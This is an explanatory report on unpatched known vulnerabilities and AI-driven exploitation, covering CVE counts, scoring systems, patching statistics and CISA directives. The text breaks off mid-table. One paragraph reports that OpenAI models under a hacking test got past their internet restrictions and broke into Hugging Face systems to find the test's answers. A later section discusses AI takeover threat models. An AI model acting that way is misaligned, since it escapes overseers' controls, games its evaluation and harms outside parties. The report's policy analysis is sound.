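# Unpatched known vulnerabilities and the risk from capable AI agents

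## What the backlog is and how it is measured

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets an outsider read, change or control something its owner meant to protect. Once the flaw is public, it is called a known vulnerability. Vendors regularly publish patches, but owners install many of them late or never, so a great many computers have flaws that anyone can look up in a public list. The backlog consists of all known vulnerabilities still present in systems in use.

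AI models can now turn a published flaw into a working attack in hours, which used to take a skilled person days or weeks. AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, could give that ability to far more people. Patching has long been a routine job for IT departments, but it now raises AI safety questions about whether someone should make a serious push to clear the backlog of known, unpatched flaws before capable agents spread, whether that could work, and who would pay. Some people want to clear as much of the backlog as possible. Others would fix only the flaws that attackers use, replace old systems altogether, or spend the money on other defences first. All of them rely on figures about the backlog that are less reliable than they appear.

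### From discovery to installation

When a researcher finds a flaw in a program that runs on office servers, she normally reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the program and gives a date after which she will publish. Until the maintainers release a patch, a software update that removes the flaw, the flaw is a zero-day. Anyone else who finds it can attack, and defenders have nothing to install. An organisation authorised by the international CVE Program assigns the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The patch, number and a short description usually come out at about the same time.

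From the day a patch is released, the flaw it fixes is an N-day on every server that still lacks the patch. Each owner has to hear about the patch, work out which machines run the affected program, test that the update breaks nothing, and often restart a system that people are using. The time between the patch's release and its installation on a given machine is the patch gap. During this gap, an attacker may write or buy an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to gain access or control.

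In practice, these steps often happen in a different order. In July 2026 the security firm Searchlight Cyber published details of a flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large number of websites, before the flaw had a CVE number. It received one afterwards, and by 20 July *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) was reporting attacks. Some flaws are also no longer reported privately. Since 26 October 2026, the maintainers of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, have accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public postings, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026) from the German trade site KIberblick. These flaws now become public before anyone has written a patch. Over 90% of the reports the maintainers received in recent years were graded below "high".

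### Three backlogs and a pile of paperwork

People use the word "backlog" for at least three different things, and each needs different work from different people.

Most discussions of the backlog focus mainly on uninstalled patches, which are updates that the maker has released but the machine's owner has not applied. The remaining obstacles are a shortage of labour and the need for permission to interrupt a running system.

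Some products will never get another patch, because makers support a product for a fixed period and then stop. Microsoft's .NET 9, a platform for running programs, was due to lose support in May 2026, but Microsoft extended support by six months, to 10 November (Rapid7, 2026). A flaw found in .NET 9 after that date stays open until the owner moves to a newer version. A legacy system, one that its maker has abandoned or that its owner cannot update without unacceptable cost or downtime, is a harder case because it may need outright replacement.

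The rest of the backlog consists of flaws that someone has reported to the software's maker but nobody has yet fixed. Most of these are not public, so strictly they are not yet known vulnerabilities, but reporters set deadlines for making them public. According to The Next Web, more than 150 of the flaws that the AI company Anthropic had found with its models were past the company's own disclosure deadline in July 2026. Other flaws are already public and being exploited but still have no patch. Maldonado (2026), in *CISA añade doce fallos explotados en diez días y siete urgentes*, counted twelve flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities between 26 October and 4 November 2026. Three of them had no patch at the time, so installing patches faster would not have helped.

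A fourth backlog consists of vulnerability records that are missing details. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists every CVE, and its analysts used to aim to enrich each one by adding details such as a severity score and the products affected. They fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. On 15 April 2026, NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, stopped trying to enrich every CVE (NIST, 2026). CVE submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*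 (2026).

NIST now prioritizes entries if attackers are known to use the flaw, the federal government uses the software, or the software counts as critical under a presidential order (roughly, programs with elevated privileges or control over access) (The Hacker News, 2026). Other entries still appear in the database but are labeled as not scheduled for analysis. NIST moved all unprocessed entries from before March 2026 into that category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the body that issued the vulnerability's identifier had already supplied one. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular entry, and NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

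An unenriched record makes the other backlogs harder to work through, because it lacks the product list that owners need to tell whether a flaw affects their machines. It does not by itself leave any machine open to attack. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database with AI-driven research in mind (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) proposed four structural changes to the whole CVE system.

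### How many flaws a year

KIberblick reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. The public tracker CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning. Both counts are already more than double CVE.ICU's total of 48,150 for all of 2025. NIST's record output of 42,000 enriched entries would cover well under half of either count.

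Forecasters only partly anticipated this surge. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association of security teams, had considered a total of 100,000 or more plausible, with the top of its 90% interval near 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). A later forecast, reported in June by Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), was far lower. The surge came late in the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, shows 57,883 CVE records for the first eight months. If its count and CVE.ICU's are comparable, about 40,000 more arrived in the following ten or eleven weeks.

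Those totals are a poor measure of how many dangerous new flaws there are. The team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, assigns CVE numbers to its bugs on the principle that any bug might matter for security. Jericho (2026) points out that the team knows some of its CVEs are not real vulnerabilities, and it was the third-largest publisher of CVEs in 2025. The CVE Program has also let more organisations issue numbers, which raises the count whether or not software gets worse. Help Net Security adds that two large cataloguers have been filling in old records. The totals also leave some flaws out. Ullrich notes that many flaws in WordPress plugins never get a number. Still, the change in 2026 is too big for record-keeping alone to explain. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what his company sees to people searching for flaws with AI.

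### Severity, likelihood, and evidence of attack

No organisation fixes every known vulnerability, so three tools have been developed to help decide which to fix first. People often use them interchangeably, although they measure different things.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how an attacker can reach it and how much damage a successful attack does. The NVD rates scores of 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, which owns the standard, warns in a section heading that the base score measures severity, "not Risk". The base score doesn't account for whether anyone is attacking the flaw or what the affected machine is used for. Users can add this information through further metrics, but most people see the base score. The base score also does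 little to narrow down which flaws to fix. Fixing everything at 7.0 or above can mean acting on more than half of all published flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

Empirical Security has an interest here because it helps build the main alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). This statistical model estimates each day the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. Version 5, released in June 2026, covers more than 318,000 CVEs. On the company's own measure of ranking quality, where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0, version 5 scored 0.633 and the previous version scored 0.514. An EPSS probability covers exploitation anywhere in the world, so it does not measure how likely an attack on a particular machine is or how much damage it would do.

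The third instrument, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, records flaws that attackers are known to have used, rather than predicting which ones they will use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains it, and a KEV listing helps to set the repair deadlines that CISA (2026) imposes on federal agencies. Its coverage is limited. CISA had added 324 flaws in 2026 by 27 November, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), while VulnCheck's own catalog of exploited flaws had gained 1,363, about four times as many, by the middle of that month. The date on a KEV entry is the date CISA listed the flaw, which may be well after the first attack.

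VulnCheck's figure is the source of the often-repeated statistic that attackers exploit about 1.4% of CVEs. That percentage deserves some caution because it falls whenever a harmless kernel bug gets a CVE number, although nobody is safer as a result. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, on the grounds that the number of published flaws grew partly because more organisations are now allowed to file them.

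Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested how well the two scores pick out the flaws CISA would later add to KEV. They took the CVEs that the NVD published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and reconstructed each one's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They excluded flaws already in KEV, then selected the top 5% by each score, or 1,919 of 38,368. Over the next 180 days, CISA added 40 of the 38,368 to KEV. The EPSS list contained 16 of the 40 and the CVSS list contained 5. Twenty-one were on neither list.

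EPSS did clearly but modestly better than CVSS in one period. More than 99% of the flaws on the EPSS list did not enter KEV in the window, though attackers may have used some of them without CISA noticing. For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, CVSS scored 4 out of 11 and EPSS scored 3, but 11 flaws are too few to show which is better.

The CVSS result also depended partly on luck. Thousands of flaws share a score of 9.8, and they filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the ties by publication date. Other ways of breaking them would have put between 3 and 9 of the 40 on the list, still fewer than EPSS did. Most of the CVSS scores came from bodies other than the NVD, and when the researchers excluded those scores, the CVSS list held only 1 of the 40. This is relevant to NIST's retreat because the ranking already depends on scores that outsiders supply.

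Their table of exclusions shows that 92 of the 2025 flaws were already in KEV by day 30, 70 of them within a week of publication. So more than half of the 132 flaws that CISA listed within about seven months were there in the first week. This may matter more than the contest, because a forecast has little time to be useful for those flaws. Similarly, Koscinski, Nelson, Okutan and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, found that 22.4% of the KEV flaws they studied had no EPSS score before CISA listed them, and that only 8.3% had ever scored above 0.9 by then. They took the second figure as a sign that EPSS may be unreliable. That seems too harsh, because a flaw with a 30% chance of exploitation is urgent when most flaws have almost none.

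The scores for one flaw in the Martinuz and Ceravolo data, CVE-2025-68613, changed sharply within a month of its publication on 19 December 2025. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9, from a body other than the NVD, and an EPSS probability of 3.5%. Both put it in the top 5%. By day 30 the NVD had supplied its own CVSS score of 8.8, and the flaw dropped off the CVSS list because the study's rule was to prefer NVD scores. Its EPSS probability had meanwhile risen to 64%. A team that sorted by severity in mid-January would have moved the flaw down the queue. CISA listed it on 11 March 2026, 82 days after publication.

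Scoring systems often disagree in this way. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Koscinski et al., 2026) compared four of them on 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024 and found that only 5 flaws made the top 100 of all four. In the trade article *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) advises security teams to combine evidence of exploitation with how exposed the machine is and what its failure would cost the business, neither of which is included in any public score.

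### How to read a patching time

Scores rank flaws, but measuring how fast the backlog shrinks requires patching times. These are usually summarized by the median, which is easy to misread. In a made-up example, two companies each have 100 devices that need the same patch, which comes out on day 0.

| Day | Company A patches | Company A still open | Company B patches | Company B still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
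| 5 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| 12 | 15 | 55 | 15 | 55 |
| 25 | 10 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| 90 | 10 | 35 | 0 | 55 |
| 365 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 55 |

Company A reports a median patching time of 12 days because the 33rd of its 65 completed repairs, the middle one, happened on day 12. But 35 of its 100 devices are still unpatched after a year. Counting all 100 devices, the median is 25 days. This is a better measure, but it still doesn't show how many devices stayed unpatched all year. Those 35 account for about 90% of the total days that the company's devices spent unpatched during the year.

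Company B did the same work for twelve days and then stopped. Its 45 completed repairs took a median of 5 days, which is better than A's figure even though B left 20 more devices unpatched. When all devices are counted, B has no median repair time, because half of them never got the patch. Any statistic that covers only finished repairs leaves out the slowest cases, and it leaves out more of them as neglect gets worse.

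Statisticians handle this with a survival curve, a method borrowed from medicine, which plots the share of devices still vulnerable over time. A's curve falls from 100% to 70% on day 5, to 55% on day 12, to 45% on day 25 and to 35% on day 90, then stays flat, and this flat stretch represents the backlog. The median is the first day on which the curve is at or below 50%.

Devices that disappear from view need some care. Say that 5 of A's 45 open devices leave the network on day 60, to the scrapyard or to another owner. Nobody patched them, and nobody watched them stay open for the year. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, keeps them in the calculation for as long as anyone could see them. On each patching day it multiplies the curve's previous value by

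1 − (devices patched that day ÷ devices still open and in view just before).

On day 90 that gives 0.45 × (1 − 10/40), or about 34%. The estimate is accurate only if the missing devices were similar to the ones that stayed, but a device that disappears from the scans may well be neglected.

Organisations leave some known flaws unpatched for a long time. According to the security vendor Tenable, Verizon's 2026 breach report found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of KEV flaws in 2025 than in 2024, when the share was 38%. Attackers are known to have exploited these flaws, so it makes sense to fix them first.

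### Why nobody knows the total

There is no worldwide count of unpatched vulnerabilities. A CVE total counts distinct flaws, not affected machines, and a single flaw may affect twelve machines or twelve million. There are two main ways to count the machines. Security companies scan their customers' networks from inside, which gives them detailed data, but customers who pay for scanning are probably more careful than average. Other groups probe the whole internet from outside, but they can see only systems that respond, such as web servers and office gateways, and often have to guess the software version. Neither method covers old machines behind a firewall at an organization with no security contract, such as a clinic. Flaws in software built into other products are even harder to count, because an owner may not know that a product contains the flawed component.

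Some indirect evidence suggests that the old part of the backlog has not gone away. Zero Day Clock publishes data from the Shadowserver Foundation's honeypots, decoy machines that record what attackers try. In the first week of September 2026, attackers tried flaws with CVE numbers from 2017, 2018 and 2019. The attempts suggest that somebody still thinks these flaws are worth checking, but they don't show how many machines remain vulnerable, because trying an old flaw takes almost no effort.

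## The case for clearing known vulnerabilities before capable agents spread

Although trying an old flaw is easy, turning a successful attempt into a theft or a shutdown has usually taken a skilled person's time. Attackers have had too few skilled people to go after everyone. Those who want to clear as much of the backlog as possible think AI is removing that limit. Their argument has four premises:

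1. AI makes known vulnerabilities cheap to exploit, even on systems that no human attacker would have bothered with.
2. This ability will spread to criminals, hostile states and AI agents that nobody controls.
3. Fixes for most known vulnerabilities already exist, so most of the remaining work is installing them.
4. Repairs made before the ability spreads prevent more harm than the same repairs made afterwards.

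The argument's conclusion is that governments and companies should start a large effort now to fix known vulnerabilities, before capable AI agents spread. Most writers who support this conclusion accept only part of the argument.

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, comes closest to making the full case in her article "Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI: A Call for Urgent Action", the abstract of which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. She blames the present exposure on decades of companies shipping software quickly instead of designing it to be secure. She calls for faster repairs, "large-scale patch management coordination" and sustained investment in automated repair, before adversaries take advantage of a "rapidly narrowing window of opportunity". Installing patches is only part of what she wants, because she also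 counts unsupported legacy systems among the growing risks.

A reader who commented on Schneier's post says Hathaway gives defenders 12 to 24 months but barely explains how she arrived at that range. The reader thought it better fitted the time until anyone can run a comparable model on their own or rented hardware. Open models, by the reader's account, trail the best private ones by 6 to 24 months. If the range comes from that lag, it is a forecast about model releases and gives no reason to think that organisations can finish the repairs in that time.

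### Why the number of open systems matters

Many proposals for managing AI risk try to control which models companies build and who can use them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) urge a complementary approach they call societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread.

The backlog consists of systems that attackers can reach and that have at least one exploitable known vulnerability. It amplifies the risk from AI if adding systems to it raises the expected harm while the AI's capability and how widely it has spread stay the same.

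*N* is a number of systems, so progress should be measured by how many systems have no exploitable flaws left. A server with ten exploitable flaws can still be exploited after its owner fixes nine of them. A patching campaign could fix millions of flaws and prevent very little harm if it left one usable flaw on most machines.

How steeply harm rises with *N* depends on what limits attackers. Suppose 100,000 systems are open and attackers have enough skilled people for 1,000 break-ins a year. If owners repair half of the systems, attackers still have 50,000 to choose from and still carry out 1,000 break-ins, so the repairs prevent none. Now suppose AI lets attackers attempt a million. They could break into all 100,000 systems without the repairs and 50,000 with them, so the same repairs prevent 50,000 break-ins. This example ignores that some systems are worth more to attackers than others.

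Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue in effect that the world has been close to the first case and is moving towards the second. They describe "trailing-edge organisations", which rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install patches slowly. Such organisations are common. In a UK government survey cited in the paper, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

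Most of these organisations have avoided a disastrous attack anyway. Murphy and Stone argue that this is because attacking them wasn't worthwhile. Nearly every stage of an attack needed a person, and many people with the right skills could earn a comfortable living legally. The Conti ransomware gang, for instance, had unfilled jobs that required considerable training. Attackers also risked arrest, because investigators could often recognise them by their tools and working habits.

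AI weakens each of these limits. An agent can do work that used to need a person, beginners can use a model for guidance, and attacks written by AI carry fewer traces of whoever ordered them. Criminals may now attack firms that were never worth an afternoon of their time, because an attack may need only a few dollars of computing.

A rival explanation is that attackers hold back because they don't want to provoke governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers are bad at predicting the damage they will do. The group that allegedly attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 later said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages. The reply is reasonable, but the broader account is still an inference from economics. The survey shows that many firms have weak defences, but it can't show why attackers left them alone.

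### How the harm could happen

The most familiar route is crime and espionage. *Moving at machine speed*, a blog post from the cloud storage company Box, describes an attacker without a zero-day who needed only twenty unpatched CVEs and "a model that would do the work". Clearing the backlog would help most against attacks like this one. It would not have helped in a case that Google's threat analysts confirmed in May 2026, in which a criminal used an AI model to find a zero-day and build an exploit for it. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, this was the first known case of its kind, and the attacker struck before any defender knew about the flaw.

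An AI agent might also break into systems without being told to, because it needs data, access or computing power to finish a task. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) describes such a case, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. During an internal test of their hacking ability, several of the company's models got past the restrictions on their internet access. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosted data related to the test, to look for the answers. The incident supports fears about uncontrolled agents, but it is weaker evidence for clearing known flaws, because the models discovered at least one previously unknown vulnerability along the way, which patching could not have closed beforehand.

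Damage can also spread through software that many organisations share. The 2017 WannaCry attack encrypted files on Windows computers, demanded a ransom and spread across networks to other machines. Murphy and Stone report that it hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, while the attackers collected only about $250,000. It also disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so the flaw was already an N-day. In an attack like this, each unpatched computer endangers those around it, so harm can grow faster than the number of unpatched computers.

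### Fixes that exist but never arrive

Luta Security, a firm that helps companies handle vulnerability reports, says that the vast majority of bugs attackers exploit have a patch that owners have not applied. This gives the third premise some support. The main exceptions are products that no longer get patches and flaws that attackers exploit before a patch comes out.

A patch can exist without being available to everyone who needs it. Heartbleed was a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of the internet uses to encrypt its traffic. The fix was simple, and people who ran ordinary web servers could install it quickly. But manufacturers had also built OpenSSL into industrial control systems and network equipment, and their customers had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its own product. Murphy and Stone note that this took weeks, and never happened where the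 manufacturer had gone out of business.

In 2017, attackers breached Equifax, the US credit reporting agency, through a known flaw that already had a patch. The makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced the serious flaw in it on 6 March. The Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, which circulated the warning internally and patched within days, but its staff overlooked one web application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice them. They stole records on about 148 million Americans.

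Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems. Congressional investigators later found that the company had relied on employees to know what software was running where. Equifax had the patch, a government warning and an IT department that acted on it, but it lacked a list of its own machines. A campaign to clear the backlog would have to pay for a lot of this inventory work. The third premise is therefore mostly true, but it understates the cost.

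Organisations will also soon have more patches to install. In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told them to prepare for a "patch wave", "a rush of software updates" across all the technology they use, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. He expects AI to expose weaknesses that have built up over decades, and Computer Weekly quotes him predicting a "forced correction" in both commercial and open-source software. Part of the wave comes from an effort to help defenders. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping their strongest bug-finding models from the public while software vendors used them to fix their own products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*.

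Whitehouse's warning, which people sometimes cite in support of clearing the backlog, was about flaws that nobody had disclosed yet. It is still relevant because every new patch adds to the backlog until owners install it. An organisation still working through last year's updates when the wave of new patches arrives will have to deal with both, which is a good practical reason to clear the old ones first. Microsoft alone released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record at the time, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

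Whitehouse, too, wrote that "patching alone will not always suffice" for legacy systems, in a passage that Check Point quotes. The NCSC advised patching internet-facing systems first and automating updates where possible. In the Risky Business interview *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, he argued that organisations also need to expose fewer systems to the internet.

### The adaptation buffer

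The case for hurrying depends on a period in which defenders know what attacks are coming and most attackers can't carry them out yet. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named this period the adaptation buffer. She was responding in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors indefinitely.

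Toner argues that although training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming chip in a couple of years. A government that wanted to stop the ability to hack a power grid from spreading would therefore have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success. She would rather treat the delay before such abilities spread as "a limited time window" for building defences. Governments and companies can lengthen that window by temporarily holding back new capabilities, or by forecasting them earlier so that preparation can start sooner.

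Toner's suggestions for cybersecurity include helping infrastructure operators rework their practices, building the best models into defensive software and planning for recovery after large attacks. She doesn't mention patching known flaws, and she stresses that she is no expert in the field. Those who use the buffer to argue for clearing the backlog are therefore extending her idea, though this seems natural, since it is hard to see how an operator could rework its security and leave years of patches uninstalled. Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short, or the changes at infrastructure operators too difficult, to prevent huge damage.

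Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model in April 2026 was close to a trial of this idea. According to Fortune (2026), the company gave access only to a small group of large technology firms, hoping to give defenders time to strengthen their systems. Luta Security reports that Anthropic expected comparable models to become public within six to eighteen months. Counted from April, that means between October 2026 and October 2027, and the first of those dates has already passed. According to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, the head start was temporary, and competitors, states and well-funded criminals were almost certainly working towards the same ability.

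Each new level of capability starts another buffer period before it spreads. A repair effort that comes too late for models like Mythos might still be in time for more dangerous ones. The argument therefore depends less on a particular deadline, but it is also harder to say when the effort would have failed.

### Hardening software against AI takeover

Some people who worry more about AI systems seizing control from humans than about criminals have considered a more ambitious plan in forum discussions. AI companies would use their own unreleased models to find and fix every flaw those models can detect in open-source software, and would work with makers of critical network equipment to fix flaws in their products. An AI system attempting a takeover would then have fewer ways to break into computers.

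This plan covers all findable flaws, most of which nobody has disclosed, so it can't assume that fixes already exist. Somebody has to write each patch and get the software's maintainers to accept it. Many maintainers are volunteers who work at human speed. They would need to be especially careful during such a campaign, because attackers could use AI to submit subtly harmful code. Some flaws, such as Spectre and Meltdown, are partly in the processor hardware, and software fixes for these can slow machines down. Nobody has settled who would pay for this work.

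There is some theoretical support for clearing known vulnerabilities before capable agents spread. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. A system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who spends enough can in principle find them all. But Murphy and Stone point out that real systems keep changing, and even security fixes can introduce new flaws.

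A larger difficulty is that publishing a patch also reveals the flaw it fixes. If AI companies release thousands of patches and owners install them at the usual pace, thousands of previously unknown flaws will become publicly known (N-days) while many machines are still unpatched. The plan therefore needs fast installation even more than the narrower plan does.

Clearing only the known flaws would probably protect less against takeover than against crime. A system capable of seriously attempting a takeover could presumably find zero-days itself, since OpenAI's models did so during a test. Known flaws matter most to attackers, human or artificial, who can exploit a published flaw but can't easily find a new one. There may be many such attackers, including agents that cause trouble well short of a takeover. Toner explicitly leaves takeover out of her argument, because people have long experience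 adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

### Whether to repair now or later

Critics mostly accept that AI makes known flaws easier to exploit and that this ability will spread, but they dispute how much this changes. The Center for Internet Security's *Mythos AI*, for example, warns security leaders against confusing "acceleration with transformation", since most flaws that AI finds will belong to familiar types. The case for clearing known vulnerabilities first depends more on its premise about timing, which is easier to doubt.

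The best reason to wait is that AI will also make defence cheaper. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) expects AI-assisted defenders to have the advantage eventually, partly because models will get better at writing secure software. Murphy and Stone agree that AI could keep an inventory of a company's machines, which might have prevented the Equifax breach, and could rule out flaws that don't affect a particular system. If so, an organisation that spends heavily on patching by hand this year may be paying for work that will cost much less in two years.

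Murphy and Stone still think organisations should act early. If attacks increase across the economy at once, everyone will try to hire from the same small pool of security staff. Modernising a neglected network can also take years, so an organisation that begins after its first serious attack stays exposed for most of that time. They doubt AI will speed up this work much in the near term, because each company's network is different and someone has to fit the new tools to it. Writing patches faster won't help these companies much either, because they are already slow to install existing ones.

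Delaying a repair is worthwhile only if it saves more money than the harm it is expected to cause. Suppose a clinic could update its systems for $50,000 today or, with better AI tools, for $30,000 in a year. If a break-in would do $1 million of damage in total, the $20,000 saved by waiting is not worth it once the delay adds more than 2 percentage points to the chance of a break-in. But if the clinic would bear only $200,000 of that damage, and patients and other hospitals the rest, waiting is in the clinic's interest until the added risk reaches 10 points. Between 2 and 10 points, the clinic therefore has a financial reason to wait even though the total expected harm exceeds the savings.

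The clinic's decision also depends on three assumptions, which later sections examine. The first is that the clinic can finish the update before attacks increase. The second is that newly discovered flaws will not reopen its systems a month later. The third is that attackers who can no longer use an old flaw will not just get in with a stolen password.

Even if the timing premise holds, it supports early repairs but doesn't show that anyone should try to clear the whole backlog. Attackers are known to have used only a tiny share of published flaws, and fixing those first would be far less work. People who favour clearing more of the backlog reply that this share comes from a period when writing an exploit took skilled labour. Once an AI model can do that work for a few dollars, they expect attackers to start using previously ignored flaws, and past attacks would be a poor guide to which ones.

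## The case for fixing only what attackers use

The first argument for fixing only the flaws that attackers use is that there are few of them. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of real attacks appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of new CVEs. A year earlier the figure was 1.9%. Some of the 495 are old flaws that attackers had only just started using, so the percentage isn't the probability that attackers will ever use a flaw published in 2026, but any reasonable estimate of that probability is low.

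Fixing only the flaws attackers use also saves labour. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 unpatched flaws, 70 of which attackers will eventually use, and enough staff to fix 500 a year. If the staff work in no particular order, they will fix about 7 of the 70 in the first year. If they know which 70 matter, they can fix them all within two months and spend the rest of the year on backups or on replacing old machines. Clearing the whole list would take ten years, and 4,930 of the repairs would stop no attack. Many of those repairs would also interrupt running systems, and a few would break something.

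The example slightly overstates the case, because nobody knows in advance which 70 flaws to fix, and a single update often closes dozens, so 5,000 flaws may be only a few hundred jobs. But an imperfect list can still be better than choosing at random, and evidence that someone has already attacked a flaw is a very good sign that it should be fixed early. Exploited flaws also tend to be in widely used software. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024) used internet scans by the security ratings company Bitsight to compare flaws in the KEV catalog, CISA's list of exploited flaws, with other flaws. The median flaw in the catalog turned up in 2.6 times as many organisations as the median flaw outside it.

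### The 2021 directive and its results

CISA turned this argument into policy on 3 November 2021 with Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which US federal civilian agencies have to follow. The directive created the KEV catalog and set a repair deadline for every flaw on it, so that agencies would fix a few flaws quickly. According to *BOD 22-01*, attackers had used less than 4% of all known flaws, but they had used 42% of those on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

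Agencies had two weeks to fix a flaw with a CVE number from 2021 or later, and six months for an older one. CISA granted no waivers. An agency that couldn't repair a machine in time had to remove it from the network or isolate it, although CISA did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. From early 2022, CISA gave agencies three weeks for most new entries, Edwards found.

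Two early sets of figures suggest that the directive made a difference. In 2023, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported for CISA in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of KEV flaws exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal civilian agencies, but by only 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service and were not bound by the directive. A year later, Edwards published data on more than a million organisations. Agencies under the directive were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines, and organisations on average met them for only 40% of KEV flaws.

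Neither comparison isolates the effect of the order. Federal agencies also had a shared dashboard showing their open KEV flaws and had to follow other security directives. Edwards could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalog, and only on internet-facing machines. He also found that half of all KEV detections were gone within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Some of that gap probably comes from severity and publicity, which would have led owners to fix many of these flaws quickly anyway.

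More recent figures are worse. Verizon found that the share of KEV flaws that organisations fully fixed fell to only 26% in 2025, according to two CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Verizon's figures cover organisations generally, so they don't show that federal agencies got worse at fixing these flaws. But they suggest that publishing a short list of urgent flaws isn't enough to get most organisations to fix them.

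### Four questions instead of one list

A catalog listing is also an imprecise measure of urgency. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that the same flaw is much more urgent on a web server with privileged access to customer accounts than on an internal system that holds the cafeteria menu. CISA built that distinction into Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which it issued on 10 June 2026. It replaces the 2021 directive and a 2019 directive on internet-facing systems. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS severity scores, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

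An agency now sets the deadline for each flaw on each machine by answering four questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines them in roughly these terms:

- **Exploited:** Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- **Exposed:** Can an untrusted outsider reach the machine over a public network, such as the internet?
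- **Automatable:** Can an attacker reliably automate the first four steps of an attack, from looking for targets through to triggering the exploit?
- **Control:** Does the exploit give total control of the software or reveal everything on the system, or does it give only partial control or information?

CISA publishes answers to all of these except exposure, which depends on where the agency has put the machine. The sixteen possible combinations lead to these deadlines:

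| Exposed | Automatable | Control | In the KEV catalog | Not in the KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
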